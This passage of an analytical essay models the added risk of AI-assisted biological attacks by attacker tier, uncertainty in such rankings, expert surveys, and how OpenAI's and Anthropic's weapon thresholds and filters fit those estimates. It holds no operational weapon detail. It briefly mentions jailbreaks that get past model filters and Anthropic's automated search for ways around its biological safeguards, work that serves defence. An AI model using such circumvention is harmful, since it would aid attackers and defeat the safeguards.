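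*Dark Speculation* (2025), a paper on AI risk analysis, uses a simple insurance model that can accommodate all three. In a compound Poisson process, harmful events occur at random at an average rate of λ per year, and each does an amount of harm drawn from a severity distribution. For successful attacks, expected deaths are λ times the average severity, as before, and the other two measures come from

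*chance of an attack that kills at least T people = 1 − e^(−λ × P(deaths ≥ T))*

When such attacks are rare, the result is very close to λ × P(deaths ≥ T). For extinction, T is the number of people alive.

The next table uses invented numbers. Successes that don't lead to the listed outcomes kill nobody.

| Tier | Successes AI adds per year | Possible outcomes of a success | Added deaths per year | Added yearly chance of a million deaths or more | Added yearly chance of extinction |
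|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 0.02 | 10% chance of 1 million deaths | 2,000 | 0.2% | 0 |
| Experts | 0.001 | 50% chance of 20 million deaths | 10,000 | 0.05% | 0 |
| State programmes | 0.0001 | 20% chance of 50 million deaths, 0.01% chance of extinction | 1,080 | 0.002% | 1 in 100 million |

The experts add the most expected deaths, the novices add the most to the chance of an attack that kills a million people, and only the state programmes add to the chance of extinction. The second result also depends on the death toll chosen as the threshold. If it were 10 million instead of 1 million, the experts would add the most and the novices would add little or nothing.

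**Expected deaths** count every life equally, however large the attack, and a government can compare the result with deaths from other causes. Righetti, for example, argues that tens of thousands of expected deaths a year would justify targeted safeguards, but that governments should weigh those safeguards against priorities such as preventing natural pandemics. *Monte Carlo Expected Threat (MOCET) Scoring* (2025) proposes a score for AI-assisted attacks analogous to expected casualties per incident. The main weakness, as noted above, is that the average may depend mostly on the assumed cap.

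**A fixed death toll** avoids much of this problem. Under the power law, 0.1% of attacks kill at least a million people whether the cap is ten million or eight billion. Large disasters also deserve separate attention because a million deaths in one year could overwhelm hospitals and governments that could cope with the same number spread over a century. AI companies already use similar language. Anterola and colleagues quote an Anthropic threshold that refers to damage far beyond that of COVID-19.

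Setting an acceptable level of risk requires choosing a probability as well as a death toll. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one company's framework a score of zero for quantifying its risk tolerance because its thresholds included no probabilities. The measure also has an awkward cutoff, since an attack that kills 900,000 people doesn't count and one that kills a billion counts the same as one that kills a million. Even so, it is probably the most dependable of the three measures for ranking tiers, if the analyst tries several death tolls and reports whether the top-ranked tier changes.

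**The chance of extinction** matters most to people who think that future generations count as much as the present one. Millett and Snyder-Beattie assume that humanity could otherwise continue for 1.6 million years with a population of 10 billion, so extinction would cost about 1.6 × 10^16 years of life. Even a tiny reduction in the risk could then be worth more than preventing every smaller attack. They calculate the cost of saving a year of life as

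*cost per life-year = C ÷ (N × L × R)*

where C is the cost of a protective programme, N is the expected number of events in a century, L is the life-years lost in each, and R is the share of the risk that the programme removes. They consider a programme of stronger health systems costing $250 billion over the century. They assume that it would prevent 20% of the harm from ordinary biological attacks but only 1% of the extinction risk. Even on their lowest estimate of that risk, reducing it comes out at least 100 times more cost-effective than reducing the smaller threats.

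When Millett and Snyder-Beattie discount future benefits by 1% to 5% a year, reducing extinction risk is still a better use of money than reducing smaller biological threats, so the argument doesn't rest entirely on distant generations. But with that discounting, ordinary healthcare is a better use of money than reducing extinction risk on two of their three models.

The usual objection to weighting by harm is that tiny probabilities that nobody can measure determine the result. In a survey at a 2008 conference, the median estimate was a 2% chance that an engineered pandemic would cause human extinction by 2100. Millett and Snyder-Beattie's own lowest estimate is 0.00016% per century, which is 12,500 times smaller.

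That lowest estimate comes from a model in which one in 10,000 pandemics from high-risk research leads to extinction. Millett and Snyder-Beattie describe this figure as "somewhat arbitrary" but very conservative. If it were one in 10 million, the model's cost of saving a life-year would rise from $31–$1,600 to $31,000–$1.6 million, which overlaps with their estimate of $250,000–$2.5 million for preventing the larger state attacks. It is hard to imagine evidence that could distinguish between these two probabilities.

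They reply that uncertainty isn't reassuring, because when an estimate is extremely low, being unsure of it usually means the true risk is higher. This is a good reason not to dismiss extinction risk, but it doesn't help much with ranking tiers, which requires a separate extinction probability for each. Those probabilities are hard to estimate from history. A few groups, including Aum Shinrikyo, have wanted to cause extinction but lacked the means, and there is no evidence that any state programme has tried to build a weapon capable of it.

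Millett and Snyder-Beattie's extrapolation gives separate figures for terrorism and war. Under the power law, a terrorist attack has about a 0.000014 chance of killing more than 5 billion people. They assume one attack a year and a 10% chance that an attack of that size leads to extinction, so the yearly risk is about 1.4 in a million. For war, they assume one new war every two years and attribute 10% of the most extreme wars to biological weapons, which gives a yearly risk of about 0.5 in a million. The estimated extinction risk from terrorists is therefore nearly three times that from states, although states account for about 99% of the expected deaths in the historical figures.

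The terrorists' lead depends on assumptions with little evidence behind them. If biological weapons were responsible for 30% of the most extreme wars instead of 10%, states would be slightly ahead. The figure for terrorism also looks too high, because the power law covers only attacks that kill at least one person, and Millett and Snyder-Beattie apply it to every attack. Their rate of one attack a year is based on 42 bioterrorism incidents, only one of which killed anybody. Counting only deadly attacks would cut the terrorists' figure to about a fortieth, and states would then lead by about 15 to 1.

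## Checking whether the ranking survives the uncertainty

Several inputs to the calculation, including the intent rate and the average death toll, could be wrong by a factor of ten. Multiplying the inputs compounds their errors, so a tier that seems to add three or five times as much harm as another may not actually add more. But some errors affect every tier alike, which can make a ranking more reliable than the totals.

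### Five uncertain factors

Suppose that an estimate is the product of five factors. Each has a lognormal distribution, with a 90% interval that runs from a tenth of the best guess to ten times the best guess. If all five were too high by the full factor of ten, the product would be 100,000 times too high. Independent errors rarely line up like that, and some of them cancel. On a logarithmic scale, the width of the product's interval grows with the square root of the number of factors, so the product is uncertain by a factor of

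*10^√5 ≈ 170*

either way. A best guess of 100 deaths a year would have a 90% interval from about 0.6 to 17,000. If one pessimistic expert had supplied all five inputs, the errors would probably point in the same direction, and the interval should be wider still.

The best guess of 100 is a median, so the true figure is as likely to be above it as below it. The mean is much higher, because a tenfold error in one direction adds 900 deaths and a tenfold error in the other removes only 90. For a lognormal distribution,

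*mean = median × e^(σ²/2)*

where σ is the standard deviation of the natural logarithm. For one of these factors σ is about 1.4, and the mean is 2.7 times the median. For the product of all five σ is 3.13, and the mean is about 130 times the median. Two analysts could therefore summarise the same estimate as 100 deaths a year and as 13,000, and both would be right. The chance that the true figure exceeds the mean is only about 6%.

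Means and medians can also rank the tiers differently, as in this invented example.

| Tier | Median added harm | Uncertainty either way | Mean added harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3 | 10 times | 8 |
| Novices | 1 | 100 times | 50 |

The experts have the higher median, and there is a 64% chance that they add more harm than the novices, but the novices' mean is six times as high. The mean is the right measure of expected harm, and the tiers' means, unlike their medians, add up to the figure for the total. However, the novices' mean is higher only because the analyst knows less about them and gave them a wider interval. About 88% of their mean comes from the most extreme 5% of their distribution.

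A lognormal distribution also has no upper limit, so it fits success probabilities poorly. If the two rankings disagree, an analyst should probably report both and check whether the values that produce the high mean are possible.

### How far apart two tiers have to be

Now suppose that two tiers each have an estimate made of five such factors, and that one tier's median is three times the other's. If all the errors are independent, the chance that the leading tier really is the larger is

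*Φ(ln 3 ÷ (σ√2)) = Φ(1.10 ÷ 4.43) ≈ 60%*

where Φ gives the share of a normal distribution that lies below a given number of standard deviations. That is not much better than a coin toss. For 90% confidence, the medians would have to be about 290 times apart.

The errors usually aren't all independent. If an analyst uses the same death toll for both tiers and it is ten times too high, both totals are ten times too high and the ranking is unaffected. The next table shows how much more reliable shared errors make the ranking when one tier's median is three times the other's.

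| Errors that the two tiers share | Chance that the leading tier is really the larger |
|---|---|
| None | 60% |
| Two of the five factors | 63% |
| Four of the five factors | 71% |
| Four of the five, with the fifth uncertain only by a factor of 2 | 97% |

In the last row, each tier's total is still uncertain by a factor of about 100 either way, but there is little doubt about which total is larger. Even when the tiers share four factors, a tenfold uncertainty in the remaining one can reverse a threefold lead. An analyst who wants a reliable ranking should therefore work hardest on the inputs that differ between tiers, even if other inputs add more uncertainty to the totals.

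### Testing one published ranking

In Righetti's main AI scenario, STEM graduates add about 5.6 times as many expected successes as biology PhDs. A few checks show how firm that lead is. (They leave out his least-trained tier.)

The simplest check is to vary one input at a time across its plausible range. Murray and colleagues describe one way to get that range from experts. Each expert gives a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the true value lies between the two extremes. The experts answer alone, discuss their answers, and then revise them. Asking for the extremes as well as a best guess is meant to reduce overconfidence.

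Righetti gives 90% intervals for most of his inputs. Within those intervals, changing the number of people in either tier or either tier's operational success rate never puts the biologists ahead. Changing either intent rate can, because those intervals extend tenfold in each direction and the other tier's lead is less than sixfold.

The next check varies inputs that would change together. If the public record misses most attempts, it probably misses them in both tiers, and raising both intent rates tenfold leaves the graduates' lead at 5.6 times. A weaker AI would presumably help both tiers less. If it raised laboratory success only from 1% to 3% for the graduates and from 20% to 25% for the biologists, the graduates would still lead by 5.3 times. But if AI mainly helps people who already know what to ask, raising laboratory success to 5% for the graduates and 60% for the biologists, the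 lead shrinks to 1.2 times.

Analysts can also find each input's switching value, the value at which the two tiers tie if nothing else changes.

| Input | Righetti's value | Switching value | Is the switching value plausible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graduates' intent rate, per million | 0.03 | 0.0054 | Yes |
| Biologists' intent rate, per million | 0.3 | 1.7 | Yes |
| Number of graduates | 20 million | 3.6 million | No |
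| Number of biologists | 150,000 | 840,000 | No |
| Graduates' operational success | 26% | 4.6% | Probably not |
| Graduates' laboratory success with AI | 11% | 2.4% | Yes |
| Biologists' laboratory success with AI | 40% | 132% | Impossible |
| Severity of biologists' attacks relative to graduates' | 1 | 5.6 | Yes |

The ranking therefore depends on the two intent rates, how much AI helps the graduates, and relative severity. Raising the biologists' chance of laboratory success to 100% would not by itself move them above the graduates.

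Combining these results gives a rough level of confidence in the ranking. If Righetti's intervals represent independent lognormal errors, and AI's effect on laboratory success is uncertain by a factor of three for the graduates and two for the biologists, the graduates have about a 77% chance of adding more successes. If both intent rates are wrong by the same factor, the chance rises to 91%. If the biologists' attacks might also be up to ten times more or less severe than the graduates', the chance that the graduates add more harm is 82%. The ranking is therefore fairly reliable given how uncertain the totals are, although these percentages depend on using Righetti's best guesses as the centre of each range.

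Brown and Cox (2011) point out in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* that information has no value if it can't change a decision, even if it makes predictions more accurate. By that standard, a better count of graduates is worth little here. A trial of AI's effect on the graduates would be worth more, but it would have to distinguish a gain of 10 percentage points from one of 1.4. The 2025 trial with novices was too small to do that.

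Evidence about intent might be easier to get than it seems, because the ranking depends only on the ratio between the rates at which people in the two tiers make attempts. Righetti assumes that a biologist is 10 times as likely as a graduate to make a serious attempt, and the tiers tie if the true ratio is 56. With his head counts, biologists would make about 7% of the two tiers' attempts if the ratio is 10 and 30% if it is 56. Around 20 well-documented attempts would usually be enough to tell the two ratios apart. The public record has only six or seven cases involving people with degrees, but an agency with access to classified cases might have enough.

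### Attackers who respond to the estimate

Some specialists reject this kind of calculation for terrorism altogether. In 2008 a US National Academies committee reviewed the Department of Homeland Security's bioterrorism model and objected that it gave terrorists' choices fixed probabilities, as if they were random failures. The committee advised against basing decisions on the model until the department had corrected the model's faults. Ezell and colleagues later defended the approach, arguing that probabilities about terrorists are not fundamentally different from probabilities about natural hazards.

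Brown and Cox dispute this in their paper because attackers, unlike earthquakes, might read a risk assessment and respond to it. If experts publish a ranking of five attacks by likelihood, an attacker could choose the third, avoiding the top two because defenders will be ready for them and the bottom two because they seem unlikely to work. Publishing the ranking would then have made it wrong. Another attacker, unsure what would succeed, might choose whichever attack was ranked first, in which case a random ranking would have been just as accurate.

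Secrecy doesn't remove the problem, because attackers can learn things that defenders don't know. In one of Brown and Cox's examples, attack A has a 30% chance of success and attack B has a 60% chance, and a success against an undefended target kills a million people. The defender can cut the deaths from one of the attacks to 100,000, or split the defence and cut the deaths from either attack to 200,000. A defender using a standard analysis would expect the attacker to choose B and would defend only against B. But if the attacker can find out beforehand whether B will work, he will switch to A 40% of the time. Defending only against B then saves 540,000 lives on average, while splitting the defence saves 576,000.

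Their most relevant example for ranking tiers uses invented records of past attacks.

| | Successes with attack A | Successes with attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Elite attackers | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary attackers | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| Both groups together | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

Attack B is about twice as likely as attack A to succeed for each group, but a defender who sees only the bottom row would conclude that A is four times as likely to succeed. A looks better in that row only because the elite attackers nearly always chose it. Stronger defences against A would push both groups towards B, and both would succeed more often than before.

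This is partly an argument for sorting attackers into tiers, since the mistake comes from pooling them. But sorting helps only if the tiers capture the difference that matters, and tiers defined by education may not, since skill varies so much within them. Brown and Cox, in a reply to Ezell, write that asking intelligence analysts to allow for what terrorists know may be "worse than useless" when the terrorists know things the analysts don't.

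Adaptation is probably a smaller problem for ranking tiers than for predicting targets. An attacker can change his plan after reading an estimate, but a novice can't become a trained biologist by reading one. The ranking could still shift, because the success probability depends partly on patience. Brown and Cox note that attackers who wait for favourable conditions succeed more often, so people who expect better AI next year have a reason to delay. A widely reported claim that AI has made novices dangerous could also prompt more novices to try.

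Brown and Cox also distrust the experts' probabilities because experts disagree with each other and nobody can reproduce their judgements independently. They cite research in which expert forecasts of what countries and leaders would do were slightly worse than random guesses. Forecasts of laboratory results seem to be better. Parry and colleagues found that, before the 2025 trial with novices, the median superforecaster predicted success rates of 8% without AI and 16% with it. The first forecast was close to the actual rate but the second was three times too high, so the forecasts were poor but still of some use. No comparable test exists for forecasts of how many people will attempt an attack.

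### Bunn and Mueller on nuclear terrorism

Two careful analysts can reach very different estimates of the risk of nuclear terrorism. Bunn (2006), in *A Mathematical Model of the Risk of Nuclear Terrorism*, assumed that two groups could carry out an attack and that each had a 30% chance per year of making a serious attempt. His inputs imply a 20% chance that an attempt gets past the first stage, and he put the chances of passing the next two at 40% and 70%. An attempt therefore had a 5.6% chance of passing all three stages. With 0.6 attempts a year, the yearly risk was 3.4% and the ten-year risk was 29%. Halving the chances at the first two stages cut the ten-year risk to 8%.

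Mueller (2008), in *The Atomic Terrorist*, also described a chain of steps, but as a complex series of independent barriers, and he judged the likelihood of success "vanishingly small". Downes and Hobbs (2017), in *Nuclear terrorism and virtual risk*, cite him for a yearly probability of one in three billion and the political scientist Graham Allison for a probability above one in two. They conclude that estimates differ by up to nine orders of magnitude. However, Bunn cites the same book by Allison for estimates that cover ten years. A 50% chance over ten years is about 7% a year, so the gap is closer to eight orders of magnitude.

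Such a gap can arise even when two analysts agree about how hard a typical step is, if one divides the task into three steps and the other into twenty. If each step has an independent one-in-three chance of success, the chance of passing all three is 3.7%, close to Bunn's figure for one attempt, while the chance of passing all twenty is about one in 3.5 billion, roughly a hundred million times lower. The twenty-step figure is much too low if the same groups tend to pass every step. Bunn warns that the choice of model usually introduces far more uncertainty than the values of the inputs, but he doesn't try to estimate how much.

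Nobody carried out a nuclear terrorist attack in the ten years after Bunn's paper, but this does little to settle the dispute, because his own figures gave a 71% chance of that outcome. Someone who had thought Bunn and Mueller equally likely to be right should have raised the probability that Mueller was right only from 50% to about 59%. In an article for NDU Press (2018), Allison asked whether his 2004 assessment had been wrong. He recalled that after September 11, 2001, anyone betting against another attack on the United States that killed more than 100 people over the next 16 years could have got odds of 1,000 to 1.

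Downes and Hobbs call nuclear terrorism a "virtual risk", meaning that there is too little relevant data for anyone to estimate its probability with much confidence. For instance, they observe that Bunn based one of his estimates on two groups, neither of which had succeeded. They would still use the models to find out where analysts disagree and what to study next. Bunn similarly argues that a model breaks one unanswerable question into several smaller ones, some of which have evidence behind them, and that readers who dislike his numbers can substitute their own.

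This seems right, and it is a good reason to write the numbers down even when nobody trusts the total. Without numbers, Bunn and Mueller could only disagree about whether the risk is large or small. The biological calculation is somewhat easier to test than the nuclear one because researchers can run trials of the laboratory steps, but the intent rate is much closer to a virtual risk.

We can sometimes decide how to act without resolving the disagreement. Bunn calculated that even a 1% chance of a $4 trillion loss over ten years would mean an expected loss of $40 billion per decade, and *A Response to Nuclear Terrorism Skeptics* argues that the difference between 1% and 20% matters little when deciding how to respond. That reasoning holds for a twentyfold disagreement. But if the chance is one in three billion a year, the expected loss is about $1,300 a year, and almost no precaution would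 be worth the money.

### Surveys of the total risk

Surveys give another check on the totals. Righetti took some of his inputs from a Forecasting Research Institute survey, in which Williams and colleagues also asked for the chance that humans would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. Of the experts, 59% reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology, and 78% had doctorates. They first gave an unconditional estimate, then estimates for 13 scenarios in which AI had reached some level of capability.

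The median expert gave a yearly risk of 0.3%. It rose to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting experiments, and to 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make a known virus. The superforecasters' answers were similar.

Most respondents expected AI to reach the virologists' level after 2030. Williams and colleagues then tested OpenAI's o3 model and found that it had already done so by April 2025. Taken literally, the survey implied that the median expert should raise their estimate of the yearly risk to 1.5%. But when Parry and colleagues surveyed their forecasters later that year about a slightly broader outcome, the median was again 0.3%. The respondents were different people, so the reason is uncertain, but forecasters may overestimate how much a test result will alarm them.

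The later survey's median also doesn't show how widely the respondents disagreed. A quarter of them put the risk at 0.005% or less, which is at most one outbreak in 20,000 years. Another quarter put it at 1% or more, which is at least one a century. The middle half of the answers spanned a factor of 200. Even among the 15 people who had best predicted the laboratory trial's results, the middle half of the answers ran from 0.01% to 0.725%.

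After Parry and colleagues revealed the trial's results, 65 of the forecasters answered again. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and 9 raised it, and the median fell to 0.2%. The answers also moved closer together. The forecasters may have learned from the results, but they had also seen each other's forecasts and could have converged on a wrong number.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports much higher figures from a Delphi study, in which experts answer in several rounds and see the group's responses in between. The 272 experts put the chance of catastrophic harm within five years at 10% or more for 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk, if current trends continue. For weapons and cyberattacks, the chance stayed above 10% even with practical safeguards. A 10% chance over five years is about 2% a year, seven times the 0.3% in the two earlier surveys.

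The comparison isn't fair, because this category includes cyberattacks, and a financial loss of more than $100 billion counts as catastrophic even if nobody dies. The experts' answers may also be too high. If 18 independent risks each had a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe within five years would be 85%. The risks overlap, which lowers that figure, but probably few of the experts would have accepted anything near it if asked directly.

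It isn't settled who should make these estimates. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) considered specialists the most valid source, but scarce. They left open whether superforecasters can usefully judge how much an AI capability helps with a given attack step. Some wanted to test language models as simulated experts, and others worried that nobody had validated them for this use.

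The headline figures in all these surveys describe total risk, so they can't confirm or refute a ranking of tiers. It would be more useful to ask for the ratio of one tier's expected successes to another's. People who disagree two-hundredfold about the total might still agree about that ratio, since many of their errors would cancel.

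## Using the ranking to set thresholds and safeguards

AI companies already separate attackers by skill when they decide how closely to guard a model, although they don't state how many attackers they expect. OpenAI and Anthropic each have two thresholds for biological weapons. The lower one covers people with modest training who want an existing weapon, and the higher one mainly covers experts or well-funded teams who want a new weapon.

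### How the two companies word their thresholds

The table compares OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) with Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). In other documents, Anthropic calls its thresholds CB-1 and CB-2, where CB stands for "chemical and biological".

| Threshold | Who the model would help | Weapon | Compared with | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | "Novices", meaning anyone with a basic relevant technical background | Known | Tools available in 2021 | More frequent attacks by non-state actors |
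| OpenAI, Critical | Experts | New and highly dangerous | Not stated | Possibly millions of deaths |
| Anthropic, CB-1 | People with a basic technical background, such as a STEM degree | Known | Not stated | "Serious potential for catastrophic damages" |
| Anthropic, CB-2 | Well-resourced teams without a world-leading specialist | New | Best AI models of 2023 | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse |

A model also reaches OpenAI's Critical level if it can make a biological threat from start to finish without human involvement, whoever is using it.

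The lower thresholds are similar but cover different parts of an attack. OpenAI's High threshold covers help with creating a weapon, while Anthropic's CB-1 covers help with both making or obtaining a weapon and using it. A model that helped novices create a weapon but not use it could reach High without reaching CB-1.

The safeguards also target different attackers. At CB-1, Anthropic recommends that developers show that individuals and small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. At CB-2, it extends this to well-resourced groups. It covers teams backed by the most powerful states only at a separate threshold, for AI that can automate the work of large research teams. OpenAI requires strong safeguards before it releases a model at the High level, and says it would halt development at the Critical level until it had specified adequate safeguards.

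OpenAI repeated its biological wording in its May 2026 *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet new laws. OpenAI (2026) described the older document as still the foundation of its approach, and in August it was still using the High and Critical levels to classify its models' cyber abilities. Anthropic last changed CB-2 in May 2026. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* record a later change, on October 19, 2026, but that change concerned the testing of safeguards. Anthropic had built an automated system to search for ways around its biological filters, partly because it expects to face more sophisticated attackers than outside testers can imitate.

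### What the thresholds imply about attackers

Readers have to infer what the companies assume about attackers, because neither gives a population or an intent rate with its thresholds.

The lower thresholds seem to concern a large number of potential attackers with little training. Anthropic's example of a STEM degree matches a tier that Righetti puts at about 20 million people. Anthropic made a similar argument in May 2025, when it decided that its security standard for models at the lower threshold need not protect against sophisticated insiders. It reasoned that the danger came from large numbers of users getting access to an unguarded model, and that the few employees capable of stealing one didn't affect the risk much. This reasoning, based on the number of people with access, seems right if a thief keeps the model private, but if the thief published it, everyone would have access.

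For CB-2, the only group Anthropic counts is the world-leading specialists, whose number it puts in the hundreds. It describes a typical team as having millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes. Such a team can't recruit these specialists, so we can't use the number of specialists to estimate how many teams would attempt an attack.

None of the four definitions includes intent. In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic argues that a biological attack could be so damaging that the expected harm is substantial even if attempts are rare. It cites Righetti's estimate to support the claim that AI could materially raise the likelihood of an attack, but says there is great uncertainty.

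A very small tier could justify a separate threshold if its attacks were severe enough. In Righetti's main AI scenario, which also doubles the graduates' intent rate, the 20 million STEM graduates add about 0.033 successful attacks a year. At 500,000 expected deaths each, that is 16,500 deaths a year. Anthropic's report quotes an estimate of 7 to 13 million excess deaths from COVID-19. If a successful attack with a new weapon killed 10 million people, well-resourced teams would match the graduates' added harm with one additional success about every 600 years. These teams could deserve as much attention as the graduates even if they were rare and mostly failed. Nobody has a good estimate of the number of teams, so whether AI adds even that much is a guess.

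Neither company has a threshold for experts who want a known weapon. In its newer framework, OpenAI puts a model that "lowers barriers to experts" in the lowest of three tiers. But in Righetti's scenario, biologists making known viruses account for about 15% of the successes that AI adds among biologists and graduates, and for a larger share of the added harm if their attacks are more severe. A model that helped experts that much would probably help novices enough to reach the lower threshold anyway. The missing threshold matters more for the design of safeguards, which might stop a novice's questions but miss an expert's.

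A company's choice of measurement can also build in an assumption about the attackers' tier. In a trial that Anthropic describes in the February report, participants had two days to write a plan. Those with only the internet scored 25% on average, and those who also had Claude Opus 4 without safeguards scored 63%, about 2.5 times as much. Anthropic had set 2.8 times as the threshold for stronger safeguards. But no score can exceed 100%, so a group that scored above 36% without AI could never reach that ratio, however much the model helped, and the test can work only for people who start with low scores. Anthropic didn't rely on this test alone, and gave Opus 4 the stronger safeguards because it could no longer rule out the need for them.

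### Anthropic's findings in 2026

Earlier in 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos Preview had probably crossed CB-1, according to *CB Threat Models*, an online summary of Anthropic's definitions. In its June system card (a developer's report on a model's abilities and risks) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic found that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly uplift well-resourced attackers, but that the model had not crossed CB-2. Anthropic still introduced protections against both kinds of weapon, according to gentic.news.

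These findings are compatible because CB-2 requires the model to substitute for the scarce specialist, so that a team could develop and use a new weapon without one. A model that gave significant help, even doubling a strong team's chance of success by making all of its work easier, might still not meet CB-2.

The threshold's wording has changed, though. Anthropic (2026), in its history of the policy, records that in March 2025 it added a threshold for models that could substantially help "moderately resourced state programs". By early 2026 the wording referred to moderately resourced teams with expert support. The current wording about replacing specialists dates from May 26, 2026, two weeks before the Mythos 5 system card. Anthropic calls this a clarification, according to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*. It may well be one, and the new wording does identify a specific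 obstacle that evaluators can try to test. But "could significantly uplift well-resourced attackers" sounds much closer to the old threshold than to the new one.

AI that replaces the specialist removes a step instead of making every step easier, so it mostly helps teams that have money and competent staff but couldn't recruit the right person. These teams presumably outnumber those that already have a specialist, and CB-2 is now about the teams without one.

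By August, Anthropic was acting as though its models had crossed CB-1 but not CB-2, according to Webull's summary of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026). It also treated Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, as reaching only CB-1.

The gentic.news article argues that gaps in measurement bias such verdicts towards "not crossed", and recommends intermediate warning levels. In *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment*, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio expects dangerous biological capability to emerge along a spectrum of uplift instead of at one clear line. An estimate of added harm suits a spectrum better than a threshold does. If a model raised strong teams' chance of success from 10% to 20%, the estimate would count the 10-percentage-point increase whether or not the model had replaced anyone. But a company would then have to defend a figure for how many such teams exist, and Anthropic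 acknowledges that it is unsure even about attackers' characteristics and skill levels.

### Broad safeguards or a search for large programmes

If numerous weak attackers account for most of the risk, measures that apply to everyone should come first. AI companies can filter their models' answers, and companies that synthesize DNA can screen their orders. Neither has to know in advance who the attackers are, which helps greatly when they are a few people among tens of millions. SecureBio would go further and keep advanced biological capabilities away from unverified users by default.

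Montague, who thinks only well-resourced developers could make a catastrophic new agent, draws the opposite conclusion. He thinks controls on large numbers of biologists are damaging, and would put intelligence gathering first because a programme big enough to succeed would leave a large footprint. This is hard to reconcile with his view that the most likely attackers are organisations small enough to escape notice. His policy works only if agencies can find such programmes by deliberately looking for them. It would also do little about a graduate working alone on a known virus, who may leave hardly any footprint.

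Broad measures do have costs. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false positives, while still barring work such as virology and toxicology. The remaining restrictions presumably fall hardest on virologists and toxicologists, nearly all of whom have legitimate reasons to ask.

A model's filters can obstruct far more innocent people than there are attackers. Suppose that 10 million STEM graduates use a model and its filters wrongly obstruct 1% of them, or 100,000 people, in a year. At the intent rate Righetti chose for graduates (0.03 per million, before his AI scenario doubles it), the expected number who begin a serious attempt that year is about 0.3. The filters would obstruct over 300,000 innocent people for every attacker.

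That could still be worthwhile. In Righetti's AI scenario, AI raises a graduate's overall chance of success by 2.6 percentage points, which adds about 13,000 expected deaths per attempt. Filters that removed all of that help would save about 3,900 lives a year on average but inconvenience 100,000 people. At the intent rate in his appendix, they would save about 130 lives a year. I expect most people would accept the inconvenience to save 3,900 lives a year, and many would accept it to save 130, but the answer depends on the intent rate.

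Filters probably also work better against weak attackers than strong ones. Anthropic expects a non-expert to need dozens of answers over weeks or months, so it worries most about jailbreaks (ways of getting past a model's safeguards) that work reliably for that long. It would be less confident in its safeguards if short interactions turned out to help a lot. An expert stuck on one problem might need only a short interaction.

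The two policies compete for money less than the argument implies, because an AI company can filter answers but can't run an intelligence service. A government faces more of a trade-off, because it can fund either.

### Why the dominant tier may not be the best target

Even a government that knew which tier dominated wouldn't yet know where to spend its money. It would also need to know how much of each tier's harm a measure could prevent, and at what cost:

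*harm averted per dollar = tier's expected harm × share prevented ÷ cost*

In an invented example, experts cause 3,000 expected deaths a year and novices cause 1,000. A programme to detect dangerous experts costs $100 million a year and prevents 5% of the deaths they cause, which saves 150 lives, or 1.5 per million dollars. A screening system aimed at novices costs $50 million a year and prevents half of the deaths they cause, which saves 500 lives, or 10 per million dollars. Although experts are the dominant tier, the money saves more lives when spent on screening novices. The detection programme would have to prevent a third of the deaths caused by experts to save as many lives per dollar.

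The best target can change as spending rises. If each further $50 million on screening halves the harm that remains, the second payment saves 5 lives per million dollars, the third 2.5 and the fourth 1.25. After three payments, the government should shift its spending to the expert tier.

The right measure of harm depends on the policy as well. Filters on a model can prevent at most the harm that AI adds, whereas DNA screening could also stop people who never use AI. In the first section's invented example, perfect filters would prevent only 2 of the state programmes' 82 units of harm. Better outbreak detection might cut every tier's harm by roughly the same proportion, in which case the ranking of tiers is irrelevant to it. Both companies' plans for their higher thresholds include work of this kind, with OpenAI contributing to pandemic preparedness and Anthropic recommending policies for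 early detection and response.

Estimating risk per person instead of per tier helps with decisions about exemptions. Anthropic's February report describes a life sciences company that could use up to 10,000 exemptions from the biological filters. Righetti puts the intent rate of PhD biologists at 0.3 per million, ten times the graduates' rate. If all 10,000 people were PhD biologists, they would begin 0.003 serious attempts a year. If AI raised each attempt's chance of success by 13 percentage points, as in his scenario, it would add one success about every 2,600 years. At 500,000 deaths per success, that averages nearly 200 deaths a year before vetting, which should lower the figure. The unvetted average is small compared with the total for all biologists, but large enough that the quality of the vetting matters.

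Head counts are also more useful than counts of messages. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, reports a gap in the company's safeguards that lasted 11 months. The risk depends less on the number of chats than on how many contractors there were and how many of them had any interest in an attack. If there were 100,000 contractors, and they resembled Righetti's STEM graduates, the expected number of serious attempts among them would be about 0.003.

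### What an estimate should report

Anyone who uses a ranking of tiers to argue for a threshold or a safeguard should provide the following.

- Definitions of the tiers that would let somebody else count their members. "Well-resourced" isn't enough by itself, but Anthropic's footnote about millions of dollars and recent PhDs is a start.
- An intent rate that is separate from the success probability, with the same definition of a serious attempt for both. OpenAI says it estimates the probability and severity of biological harm, but its published risk tiers describe only what a model can do.
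- The baseline. In February Anthropic called its models' contribution to catastrophic risk from these weapons "very low but not negligible". It applied that phrase both to the risk beyond what other developers' systems pose and to the risk if every developer had similar models and practices. Those are different comparisons, and a number for each would be more informative.
- Severity for each tier, including any cap on deaths, and the size of event that counts. OpenAI's older framework defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Its newer one includes any incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses, which would bring in many more attacks by weak actors.
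- Intervals for the inputs and for the ratio between tiers, with a note of which errors the tiers share.
- The values at which the ranking changes, and whether they are plausible. For Righetti's scenario, that would include the 5.6-fold difference in severity at which biologists draw level with graduates.
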